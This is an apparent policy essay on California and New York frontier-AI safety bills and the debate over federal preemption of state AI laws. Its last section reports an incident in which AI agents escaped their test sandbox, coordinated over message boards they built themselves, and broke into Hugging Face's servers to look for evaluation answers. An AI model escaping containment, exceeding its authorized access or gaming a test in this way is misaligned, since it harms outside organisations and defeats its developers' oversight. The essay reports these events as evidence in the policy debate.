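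The Los Angeles Times board did not answer this objection. Under the bill's standard of reasonable care, a developer that had tested its model properly would have had a defence if a criminal still misused it. The bill also would not have changed criminals' own liability, so NetChoice's phrase "not criminals" is misleading if it means that the law would have shifted blame away from them.

According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic, a frontier model developer, pushed for amendments clarifying that a company would be punished only if its model harmed the public. The final text kept an exception for imminent threats, but the amendments removed much of the worry that a company could face heavy penalties for a paperwork failure that hurt nobody.

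The comparison with a textbook is weakest for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can see how customers use the model, refuse requests and close accounts, so it is often the party best placed to stop an attack. It has none of those controls over a model that people have downloaded, so the liability objection is strongest against applying the bill to open models.

### Open models and start-ups

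SB 1047's cost threshold exempted ordinary start-ups from its main duties, but opponents argued that the bill could still affect them. The technology associations told Newsom that it would create "broad regulatory uncertainty as to which models are in scope". A growing company might have to pay lawyers to find out whether it was covered, particularly if it fine-tuned somebody else's model.

The law could also hurt start-ups indirectly, according to this argument. Many start-ups build products on open models that large companies publish for free. People who download a model can often train its safeguards away, so a cautious company might decide that it could not show reasonable care and stop publishing its most capable models. Start-ups would then lose the models they build on, even if the law never applied to them. The $100 million threshold does not resolve this problem, and the Los Angeles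 Times board did not address it.

The board did point to CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster, but opponents disputed its value. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* objected that lawmakers had reduced CalCompute to "a mere feasibility study" that might lead to nothing, and concluded that the bill had lost its one benefit to innovation. CalCompute would not have replaced open models in any case, since computing power is of limited use to a start-up that cannot afford to train a frontier model.

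The prediction that companies would have withheld models depends on how courts would have read "reasonable care". A court might have found it reasonable to publish a model whose tests showed little added danger over what was already public, because the definition of critical harm excluded information people could easily find elsewhere. Publishers of models with serious weapons or hacking abilities would have faced a much harder choice, which supporters would say was the bill's purpose.

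### Companies leaving California

Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. According to Fortune, OpenAI had warned that businesses would leave the state if he signed the bill, and had argued that the federal government should write the rules. Governors have reason to heed such warnings because departing companies take jobs and tax revenue with them.

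Greenhut's objection that SB 1047 would have become the national standard is hard to reconcile with this warning. He thinks California's market is so large that its technology rules apply everywhere in practice. If so, a developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have to comply to keep its Californian customers. The warning makes more sense as a claim about the state's reputation, if founders choose a place partly by guessing what its legislature will do next. That is plausible, but a legislature can hardly test it when considering bills one at a time.

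The companies most likely to bear the costs disagreed about the bill. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said California should enact it but called his endorsement a "tough call". Anthropic neither supported nor opposed the final text, but told Newsom that the state should have some framework for AI while Congress was doing nothing. The Los Angeles Times board did not discuss relocation directly, but its complaint about the industry's lobbying gives a reason to doubt OpenAI's warning.

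R Street's coalition also objected that some of the bill's requirements went beyond the European Union's AI Act. It reported that an EU official, Gerard de Graaf, had called the bill essential to aligning California's policy with Europe's. It argued that such policies had kept Europe from building a vibrant technology sector. But Europe's technology companies also face smaller pools of venture capital and a market divided by language, so their weakness is little evidence of what one safety law would do in California.

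Greenhut framed the choice as one between stifling a technology in its infancy, as he thinks Europe does, and letting "the market work, more or less". Two years later, Didech answered that governments took a middle course with cars, electricity and air travel, letting the industries grow and adding safeguards so that people could trust the products. His history is fair, but many of those safeguards came after accidents had shown engineers what to fix, so Greenhut could cite the same examples as support for waiting.

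### China

The China argument became more prominent after SB 1047. When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a 2025 bill restricting children's use of companion chatbots, Greenhut praised the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI in *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now*. He wrote that it was better for American companies to lead than "less-accountable Chinese ones". He also cited a warning from his R Street colleague Adam Thierer that state bills would threaten American competitiveness, especially against China.

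The argument about competition with China holds only if state rules significantly slow American laboratories while Chinese ones keep their pace. Writing a safety protocol would take a company that spends $100 million on training very little time. A ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk could have caused a much longer delay, perhaps months, if a company struggled to fix the problem. SB 1047 also required developers to protect their models against theft, which would have helped American laboratories compete, since a stolen model would directly help a foreign rival.

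The Los Angeles Times board's case for the bill does not answer this objection. The most direct answer came from Hochul in her reply to the Wall Street Journal. She called it "absurd" to suggest that thoughtful regulation hands victory to China, and said that America's advantage came from talent, scientific breakthroughs and public confidence. She was defending a pause on large data centers, which can slow the growth of computing capacity, at least in New York. Her answer suits the RAISE Act better, because publishing a safety framework does not reduce computing capacity.

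### Whether existing law is enough

Critics of SB 1047 often asked for a different kind of law, and few said outright that existing law was sufficient. Thierer, quoted by Greenhut, wrote that regulation should deal with what systems do and should not "bottle up underlying system capabilities." Under his approach, a state would prohibit harmful uses, such as fraudulent deepfakes, but would not regulate how developers design and train models.

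Greenhut also doubted the government's competence. In his R Street Institute column *Lawmakers think they are smart enough to control AI*, he compared SB 1047 with California's inability to pay unemployment benefits without sending billions of dollars to fraudsters. He later quoted Assemblymember Jim Wood, who admitted knowing very little about AI but preferred possibly "doing this wrong" to nobody doing anything. But legislators regularly regulate medicines and bridges without being chemists or engineers, and the bill left most technical choices to the developers.

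The claim that existing law is enough is stronger when it rests on ordinary negligence law. People injured by a careless company can often sue it already, and the standard test is whether the company met its duty of reasonable care. A critic could say that SB 1047 mostly restated this duty and added paperwork. Supporters could reply that if the duty already existed, the bill was not the radical burden its critics described.

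However, negligence suits have gaps that matter for catastrophic harm. They normally begin after someone is hurt, and a company that caused a mass-casualty attack might owe far more than it could pay, so the threat of a suit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst cases. Courts have also not settled how negligence applies when a stranger misuses a model. SB 1047 addressed the timing by requiring tests before release and letting the Attorney General act on an imminent threat. It did little about a company's inability to pay, since lawmakers had not required developers to carry insurance. The Los Angeles Times board relied on the lesson it drew from data privacy rather than on these gaps.

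### What happened to the objections after SB 1047

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act lack many of the provisions that opponents of SB 1047 had attacked.

| Objection to SB 1047 | Provision concerned | Later state laws |
|---|---|---|
| The harms are speculative | Duties to prevent critical harm | Still aim at catastrophic harm |
| Developers answer for other people's misuse | Duty of reasonable care | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act rely mainly on published safety frameworks |
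| Developers need a "kill switch" | Full shutdown capability | Absent from SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| The state could block new models | No release at unreasonable risk | Absent from SB 53; in the RAISE Act as first passed, but not as amended |
| Small companies would suffer | Floor of $100 million in training cost | Heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue |
| Auditors and officials would second-guess developers | Yearly outside audit; a state Board of Frontier Models | No audit requirement in SB 53; yearly audits in Illinois; a new rule-writing office in New York |

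Of the objections raised in 2024, only the claim that the harms are speculative applies unchanged to the RAISE Act. New York's definition of catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, or over $1 billion in damage, according to *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」* in World Journal, a Chinese-language American newspaper. Someone who thought such events imaginary in 2024 had the same reason to oppose the RAISE Act. But because the act mostly requires disclosure, it burdens companies less than the 2024 bill would have if those events never happen.

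Some opposition continued. OpenAI and similar companies had concerns about SB 53, which Wiener took as a sign that the bill was "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Alessi's op-ed in the Albany Times Union applied the lost-innovation argument to the RAISE Act. TechNet's objection to Illinois's SB 315 was narrower. It concerned outside audits and does not depend on whether the harms are real. OpenAI endorsed that bill despite its audit rule.

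Greenhut's columns show a similar shift, at least in emphasis. His October 2025 column, written shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, called SB 1047 "a convoluted mess" but did not name the new law. He complained in general terms that Newsom had signed some "problematic" AI bills, but he considered the safeguards in SB 243, a chatbot law, mostly reasonable. His main worry was now the number of state bills, which he thought left California making policy for the whole country. He advised starting slowly with rules against obvious harm. SB 53 is a more cautious start than SB 1047, but it does not address the kind of obvious harm he meant.

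The provisions that opponents defeated are now coming back in New York too. On 21 September 2026 Hochul said the state would study whether AI systems need an emergency shutdown mechanism, World Journal reported. Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, has introduced bills that would require yearly independent reviews and let the state set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks. Asked whether she regretted the amendments that weakened the act, Hochul did not answer directly but said lawmakers could strengthen it in the next session. Boards that never took a position on SB 1047 may therefore have to take one on its central provisions.

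Greenhut's preferred remedy in 2025 was no longer a governor's veto. Citing Thierer, he suggested that Congress might "disarm these meddlesome state legislatures".

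## Boards on whether Washington should override state AI laws

When Greenhut suggested in October 2025 that Congress take away state legislatures' power to regulate AI, the Senate had already rejected one proposal to do so, and others soon followed. Only one article about these attempts is definitely an editorial. In Bloomberg's *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow* (2025), published on 4 December, the board asked whether it was wise to let fifty statehouses regulate AI. Two other articles read like editorials but carry no byline or label. *States wise to urge cautious approach to AI* (2025), from The Daily World in Washington state, favored Congress letting the states act. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's unified approach is the right AI regulatory path* backed the White House.

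Searches found no editorial on preemption in the Wall Street Journal or the Washington Post. The searches did not individually cover the New York Times, USA Today, the New York Post, or the papers of California, New York and Republican-led states, so other boards may well have taken positions.

### A moratorium and a federal standard

People use the word "preemption" in two ways. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe it as Congress replacing state laws with national standards. By that definition the 2025 moratorium was not preemption, because it contained no standards. Lawyers use the word more broadly. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classifies the moratorium as "express preemption" because its text explicitly stopped states from enforcing certain laws. A writer who opposes preemption may therefore oppose any federal override, or only one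 that sets no national standards.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Under the moratorium, California's Attorney General could not have enforced that requirement and no federal requirement would have replaced it, so a company could have taken its framework off its website. Under a federal standard that works as a ceiling, federal law would require the company to publish a framework, and California could not ask for more. Under a floor, California could still add a duty such as an outside audit. Either kind of standard would protect people in states with no frontier law, but the moratorium would not.

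The moratorium also covered far more than frontier models. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, quotes the House text, which barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. She expected it to nullify thousands of state rules. The R Street Institute, which favoured the moratorium, said it reached only laws that specifically target AI. On that reading, a state could still have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot under its ordinary fraud law.

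Supporters of the ten-year moratorium wanted consistent rules and time for Congress to write a national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. But nothing in the plan made Congress use that time, and ten years without state rules would have removed most of companies' reason to ask for a federal law. A moratorium of a year or two would have been much easier to defend as a pause. The three-year clause in the June 2026 House draft was closer to that length, and it came with federal safety rules.

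### Leaving the states free until Congress acts

The best case for this position is that Congress is not offering an alternative. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), Sanders, a data scientist, and Schneier, a security expert, described a Congress "seemingly unable to act". The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes a similar argument from Just Security, a law and policy journal, that Congress had yet to regulate private-sector AI in any meaningful way and was unlikely to do so soon, while states had passed laws on its use in schools, jobs, housing and health care. If that forecast is right, blocking the states would leave no rules at all, rather than a uniform federal law.

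O'Donoghue added that a moratorium would halt "the experiments that drive smarter policy". States can try different rules, and other states or Congress can copy whatever works. However, these experiments are informative only if the states' laws differ. Companies complain about those differences, so supporters of state experiments have to accept some patchwork.

The case for letting states experiment is also weaker for frontier models than for hiring software. A state that regulates hiring software can check after a year or two whether rejected applicants are better off. Catastrophic harms are so rare that no state will be able to tell whether its law prevented one. California, New York and Illinois have also passed very similar laws, though they can still learn some things from each other, such as whether Illinois's yearly audits find problems that published frameworks miss.

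### Accepting preemption in exchange for a strong federal standard

Colorado's attorney general wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* that Congress could appropriately preempt state regulation if the federal framework was "robust and protective" and state attorneys general could enforce it. He accepted much of the industry's complaint, warning that state action could create "a patchwork quilt of obligations" and citing as an example the costs that his own state's law put on businesses using AI in hiring.

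This exchange suits frontier models well. A developer trains a model once and releases it nationwide, so a state can hardly regulate the training without affecting the rest of the country. A strong federal law would give the developer one set of rules and protect people in the many states that have passed nothing. Weiser's enforcement condition also addresses the danger that an administration hostile to the law would not enforce it.

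Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium on similar grounds. In a New York Times op-ed quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee list, he wrote that without a clear plan for a federal response, a moratorium would bring "the worst of both worlds". He also thought AI was advancing too quickly for a ten-year commitment of any kind. The op-ed gives his view, not that of the Times' board.

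People who want a strong federal standard disagree about whether states should be able to exceed it. *The Patchwork Myth*, an April 2026 article in the conservative magazine *Commonplace*, accepted that preemption would be useful if state laws really did diverge widely, provided that federal law set a floor for children's safety and consumer protection. Companies would have little reason to support that bargain, because they would still have to obey any stricter state laws. Weiser instead offered companies an end to separate state rules, which they want, in return for a strong federal standard and state enforcement.

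A strong standard can also go out of date. Duties that Congress writes for today's models may not cover what later models can do, and under a federal ceiling the states could not fill the gap. An expiry date helps, because Congress would have to renew the override or let the states regulate again. But it might also make companies reluctant to accept stricter federal duties in exchange for an override that could end after three years.

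### One national rule now, or a block on state rules without one

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, compared AI with bicycles in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025). It argued that states make cyclists wear helmets but do not regulate bicycle design. States could likewise decide how schools and police use AI and leave regulation of its development to Washington.

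The bicycle comparison is a much better argument for a federal standard than for a moratorium. States can leave bicycle design alone because a federal agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, has regulated it since the 1970s, including brakes and reflectors. No federal agency has comparable rules for frontier models.

Asked whether a national standard would be weak, the Center for Data Innovation said it might or might not be stronger than state rules. Its main point was that Congress, unlike the states, has to weigh national security and competition with China. A rule that looks tough to one state might be disastrous for the country. This is the best argument for a single rule, even a modest one. The think tank disagrees here with Weiser, who would not give up state laws without knowing what would replace them.

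The think tank also denied that preemption is an amnesty for AI companies, arguing that it removes only duplicate or conflicting state accountability. That would be true of a law with federal penalties, such as the FRONTIER Act, but it would not have been true of the moratorium as applied to frontier safety, because there were no federal duties for the state ones to duplicate.

Some people wanted to block the states even without a federal standard. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (June 2025) attacked the reasoning that the Los Angeles Times board had used a year earlier. According to the article, legislators kept repeating that they must "get ahead of this thing" because they regretted moving too slowly on social media. This regret had led states to propose over 1,000 AI bills that year, at a speed the writer found "deeply troubling" because the bills were so poor.

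That is a serious answer to the Los Angeles Times board, since regulating one technology too late does not make anyone better at writing rules for another. A bad early law can also do lasting damage if companies organise themselves around it. But the article also expressed relief that some of the worst bills had already failed. State legislatures were evidently rejecting bad bills without help from Congress, which weakens the case for blocking all state AI bills. Colorado later rewrote its act, though only after two years and two lawsuits.

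### Editorials before the first attempt

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, the Financial Times board wrote that AI safety rules would ideally be federal. It also thought that getting AI regulation right was worth the effort and that lawmakers should rework and clarify the vague rules. This account relies on two published replies that quote or paraphrase the editorial, the first of which appeared on 10 October.

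The Center for AI Policy replied that lawmakers should pass the rules quickly, at state or federal level, and saw no need to rework them. It also opposed limiting regulation to "high-risk environments", a phrase from Newsom's veto message, because a model built to translate documents could end up controlling a power grid. Omaar (2024), replying in *California Legislators Not Equipped to Rework AI Law*, agreed with the board that good regulation was worth the trouble. But she thought legislators did not yet know how harms from AI would develop, so redrafting would not produce an effective law.

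Omaar's reply suggests that the board did not want California to give up on regulation after the veto. A board can prefer federal rules without agreeing to stop states from writing their own, and nobody was asking it to agree to that in October 2024. Its advice to clarify the rules is equally compatible with a better state law, which SB 53 arguably became a year later, and with a federal statute that overrides state laws.

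Two boards in Washington state had asked for regulation even earlier. The Columbian, in Vancouver, published *Artificial intelligence tech requires regulation* (2024) in January under the heading it uses for its own editorials. In March it reprinted The Seattle Times' editorial *Washington state must regulate AI swiftly* (2024). Both predate the moratorium by more than a year, so neither can be taken as a position on it, though a board that wanted its own state to move quickly would probably have disliked it.

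### The 2025 moratorium

No editorial on the moratorium turned up. The closest piece from a major paper is the Financial Times' *It is time AI started to play by the rules*, published in June 2025 while the Senate was considering the proposal. It ran in Lex, the paper's business and finance column, which does not represent the editorial board's views.

The columnist backed the RAISE Act as first passed, arguing that such laws had "wrinkles" and might slow innovation but were better than nothing, because there was little chance of meaningful federal rules. This is an argument for leaving the states free to regulate, although the paper's board had preferred federal rules eight months earlier. The two views are compatible, since someone can prefer federal rules and still support state laws when federal rules are unlikely.

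Lex also told investors that safety rules protect the owners of AI companies too, an argument the endorsers of state bills had mostly left out. It cited the shareholders of Lehman Brothers and AIG, who lost money when their companies helped bring about the 2008 financial crisis. The column reported that a lobby group founded by Andreessen Horowitz had proposed exempting any developer with $50 billion or less in AI revenue. That would have exempted OpenAI, Google and Meta, and so nearly every company the law was meant to cover.

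Many opponents of the moratorium also objected to how its sponsors tried to pass it. The sponsors had put it in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Senators would have had to accept or reject a decade of AI policy along with tax cuts and health spending. Even someone who wanted a single national rule could object to passing it this way.

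The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws shows that almost no senators wanted the provision in that bill by 1 July, but it is poor evidence of what they thought about preemption. A shorter, five-year version had failed to win enough support, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after that compromise collapsed.

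### The defence bill

On 20 November 2025, Republicans tried again to override state AI laws, through the annual defence authorisation bill. Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Federalism* four days later that they still had not published their text, and he thought their haste suggested that the provision would resemble the moratorium. Without a text, editorial boards could judge the idea of preemption or the rush to pass it, but not the policy itself.

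Bloomberg published its editorial on 4 December, as House leaders were abandoning the attempt. The board first described the industry's success. AI had attracted about $150 billion in private investment by the previous year, and Goldman Sachs thought generative AI could add $7 trillion to the world economy over a decade. The board then turned to the states, where legislators had introduced some 600 AI bills in 2024 and more in 2025.

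Both parts of that opening are questionable. Most bills never become law, so the number of bills is a poor measure of how many rules companies must follow. The industry also did very well in the year legislators introduced those 600 bills, which weakens the case that state activity is holding it back. Bloomberg could fairly reply that the major frontier laws had not yet taken effect, with SB 53 still four weeks away, and that a patchwork would impose costs only once they did.

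The board asked for a "rule book", which sets it apart from people who would block state laws without replacing them. Its headline fits both Weiser's bargain and a light national rule passed immediately. In its opening, the board leans towards the light rule because it treats the industry's growth as the thing to protect.

In the Daily World's 9 December article, the writer conceded that differing laws in fifty states were "neither productive nor efficient", but argued that the states had to lead because Congress was reluctant to agree on anything and an unregulated landscape was unsafe. The Los Angeles Times board made much the same argument in 2024, including the concession about differing state laws. The writer also described a letter against the moratorium from 36 attorneys general of both parties, including Nick Brown, a Democrat from Washington state, and Raúl Labrador, a Republican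 from Idaho.

The Daily World may not have written the article itself. According to the text, Trump had signed the Genesis Mission order, which promotes AI in science, "in the past week". He signed it on 24 November, so the writer probably finished around the start of December, more than a week before The Daily World published the piece. That delay would be normal for a reprint, and newspapers in Washington state do reprint one another's editorials, as The Columbian did with the Seattle Times. If another board wrote it, counting it as The Daily World's own opinion would be a mistake.

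### The executive order

Searches found no editorial on Executive Order 14365, though lawyers and advocates criticised it at once. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, described it as blocking the enactment and enforcement of state rules, which is closer to its aim than to its legal effect. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, pointed out in *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) that the Constitution gives a president no power to preempt state law by order, and that Congress had not delegated any.

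This objection is to the method, and a supporter of a national standard could share it. The Brennan Center also objected to the policy because there was no federal regulation to fill the gap if states backed down.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights developed the second point in *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*. It said companies could now argue that complying with state law was optional, and could delay or look for friendly courts while the government sued. The firms with the largest legal teams, which already dominated the market, were best able to do this. If that is right, the order worked against a main aim of preemption, which is to spare small companies the cost of working out which rules apply to them.

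Some conservatives also had doubts. Jipping and Malcolm (2025), in *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, hoped that the president's approach would respect federalism, the constitutional division of power between Washington and the states, which they see as a safeguard of liberty. Labrador went further, telling The Daily World's readers in quoted remarks that he would "never support" the federal government telling a state how to protect its citizens within the Constitution. His objection, unlike the complaint that the order bypassed Congress, would apply equally to a statute.

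| Attempt | Objections to the policy | Objections to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Removes state rules for up to ten years and puts nothing in their place | Rides on a budget bill that needs only a simple Senate majority |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | Likely to resemble the moratorium | Last-minute addition to a bill that Congress has to pass, with no public text |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Discourages state enforcement with no federal rules to take over | A president cannot override state law without Congress |
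| White House framework and House bills, 2026 | The federal rules may be weaker than the state rules they replace, or go out of date | Few, since the proposals went through public drafts and committees |

Objections to how Washington was trying to override state AI laws mostly stopped applying in 2026. Anyone who had opposed the earlier attempts only for being rushed or unconstitutional had to decide whether the federal rules were good enough.

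### The White House framework and the House bills

The Washington Examiner published an article on preemption within days of the White House framework of 20 March 2026. Its writer preferred federal regulation to a patchwork of conflicting state laws, calling it "the only sensible approach" as the country prepared for an AI arms race with China. If the article is an editorial, the Examiner's board supported preemption before Congress had written the federal rules.

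The framework asked Congress to override only some state AI laws, those that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in an op-ed syndicated by ArcaMax that favoured preemption. Whether SB 53 imposes an undue burden is open to argument, since it mostly requires companies to publish documents. According to Commonplace's summary, the framework included federal protections for children, communities and creators, and also covered censorship, job training and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules. None of these deals with catastrophic harm, so a board that cared mainly about frontier safety would have had to ask what Congress would put in SB 53's place.

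Obernolte and Trahan answered that question in their June draft by including safety rules for frontier developers. WLF (2026), the blog of the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, called the draft the latest attempt at preemption and concluded that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved. No editorials turned up on the draft or on the FRONTIER Act that followed it.

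Searches found none from September to early December 2026 either, although the period included reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems and then the midterm elections. The break-ins strengthened the case for some rules but didn't settle who should write them. Supporters of state laws could say that a serious incident had happened while Congress was still negotiating. Supporters of a national rule could answer that agents on the internet operate across state borders, and that federal agencies have more cybersecurity expertise than a state emergency office.

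Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, continued to argue for a single rule. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (9 October 2026), he assessed Senator Cantwell's framework and accepted that federal rules could help both consumers and industry if they replaced state laws. After the elections, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he noted that many incoming members wanted what he called heavy-handed regulation, but he expected the threat of Trump's veto to push them towards something lighter.

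The vote counts support part of his forecast. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so even with their new majorities, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. But Trump cannot get preemption through the new Congress without Democratic votes, and after the 2025 moratorium few Democrats are likely to agree to it with nothing in return. From January, the realistic options are leaving states free to regulate AI or making some version of the exchange Weiser described.

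### Why a board can seem to be on both sides

A board could have opposed SB 1047 as badly drafted and still opposed preemption because it trusted California to write a better law, which is roughly what happened when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Weiser similarly criticised the costs of Colorado's law but would give up state lawmaking only for a robust federal framework. No board is known to have combined these views in an editorial. The Southern California News Group's board seems to have disliked SB 1047, but its view of preemption is unknown.

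The Los Angeles Times board endorsed SB 1047 as a stopgap and said in the same editorial that federal leadership would be ideal. The Financial Times board also preferred federal rules, but it is not known to have supported any state bill.

People who fear AI can disagree about whether federal law should override state law. A Pittsburgh Post-Gazette article, written in the "we" of an editorial and reprinted by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, said AI's dangers would probably outweigh its benefits and urged caution. Someone who holds that view could want strict federal law, because a dangerous model threatens every state, or could want as many governments as possible to have the power to act.

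A board's answer may also depend on who controls Washington. In 2025 a board that favoured light regulation had good reason to support preemption, because a Republican Congress was likely to replace state laws with something milder. The FRONTIER Act would punish violations far more heavily than SB 53 does. If the new Congress writes rules of that kind, a board that supported preemption to protect the industry may come to prefer California's law.

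## The factual disputes behind the editorials

The Los Angeles Times board endorsed SB 1047 because it considered the bill a manageable set of safeguards against a real danger. Bloomberg's board wanted a single rule book because it thought rules from fifty states might burden a thriving industry. Both judgments rest on factual claims, and readers can now check more of those claims than the boards could at the time.

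### What SB 1047 required

Opponents said the bill would expose start-ups and academics to heavy penalties and make it impossible to publish a model openly. Supporters said it would apply only to the few companies able to spend $100 million on training one model.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, compared the critics' claims with the bill. Brookings thought the most widespread error was about who had to comply. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs". Andreessen Horowitz said the bill applied to anyone who fine-tuned a model, whatever the cost. The final text contradicts both, since a company that fine-tuned someone else's model would have taken on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

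From 2027, a state agency would have reset the bill's computing thresholds every year, with the approval of the new Board of Frontier Models, and could have lowered them. But the legislature set the cost floors in the bill at $100 million and $10 million, adjusted for inflation, so the agency could not have applied the bill to companies that spent less.

Brookings slightly overstated its case when it said that the bill "essentially does not apply" to anyone below those amounts. Companies that ran large computing clusters had duties whether or not they trained models. They had to identify customers who used enough capacity to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the machines those customers were using. Brookings described these as rules on exports of cloud computing, but the text applies to customers in general. Brookings's main point still holds, because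 few start-ups rent capacity on that scale.

Brookings was more cautious about the shutdown duty. Li had argued that a "kill switch" would end open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off models that other people have downloaded. An amendment of 20 June 2024 limited the duty for copies to those "controlled by a developer", but it did not apply that limit to "a covered model", so a careful lawyer could have worried that the duty still included published models. The August amendments added the limit there too. Li's objection was therefore arguable when she made it, but wrong about the text that Newsom vetoed.

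The other two claims were that developers would have to guarantee safety and that they could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Researchers at Caltech made the first claim and called such a guarantee virtually impossible. The draft they were criticizing required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, promoted the second claim. The draft's perjury provision would not have covered an honest mistake about a model, because perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing it is false. Lawmakers removed both provisions, and Brookings thinks the misreading of "reasonable assurance" probably contributed to its removal.

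Brookings made its own mistake, which matters more than the one about exports. It said the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The enrolled text from the California Legislature puts that kind of limit on the penalties tied to training cost, but not on court orders. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction against any violation, such as a missing safety protocol, before anybody got hurt. Opponents who feared early state intervention had a point, and Brookings, one of the bill's most careful defenders, underestimated its strength.

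The text partly clarifies "reasonable care" for developers. A court would have considered the quality of a company's protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how thoroughly it investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those for comparably powerful models. A developer could therefore have judged its position partly by reading its rivals' published protocols. But if every laboratory's protocol had been poor, none would have stood out as careless.

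One of the bill's definitions looks like a drafting mistake. The bill extended a developer's duties to modified copies of its models, but it counted fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out copies that someone had altered cheaply, the case that most worried publishers of open models. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A court might still have held the original developer responsible, because critical harm included harm that the original model "materially enabled", but the developer would have had a decent argument against that.

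### Whether the harms were hypothetical

The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 called the risks it addressed hypothetical, which fairly described the record in August 2024. The bill concerned models that, according to Mission Local, "were not yet known to exist". Even a year later, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, none of the frontier companies had reached the level of risk at which SB 53 would require an incident report.

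The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face changed the available evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it back to training runs in May. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and, for many tasks, from one another. On 12 May one agent left a note in a shared internal software service, asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent used the same service to reach the internet. Agents began leaving messages for one another on the service, and by 4 July their activity had knocked it out. Staff rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, but the agents had set up a new message board by 8 July.

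By then the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards turned down. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents searched outside services for answers. Between 10 and 13 July they used exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the two events a day later.

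Most of the agents already had the correct answer by then, but they kept attacking because they had read about the test online and believed that the scoring also checked how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores. At least one agent reasoned in writing that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

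The evidence about the agents' behavior is better than the evidence about OpenAI's conduct. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine its safeguards or its response. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI for what the company knew and when. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that staff missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

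Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their systems also got into outside organisations without permission, and that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Nobody knows how many similar events companies have kept to themselves. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that no law in force requires companies to tell the public about them.

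The laboratories' own risk thresholds are further evidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model reached a critical level on the company's scale, meaning it could be capable of sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI wrote the scale and judged the result, so the finding warrants some caution. But OpenAI also paused part of its internal work on Astra until it had stronger controls, which a company is unlikely to do for publicity alone.

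Wiener told Mission Local that critics of SB 1047 "were wrong". He is right about the kind of event, because the bill was partly about models acting largely on their own, and the agents attacked Hugging Face without a malicious user or an instruction to do so.

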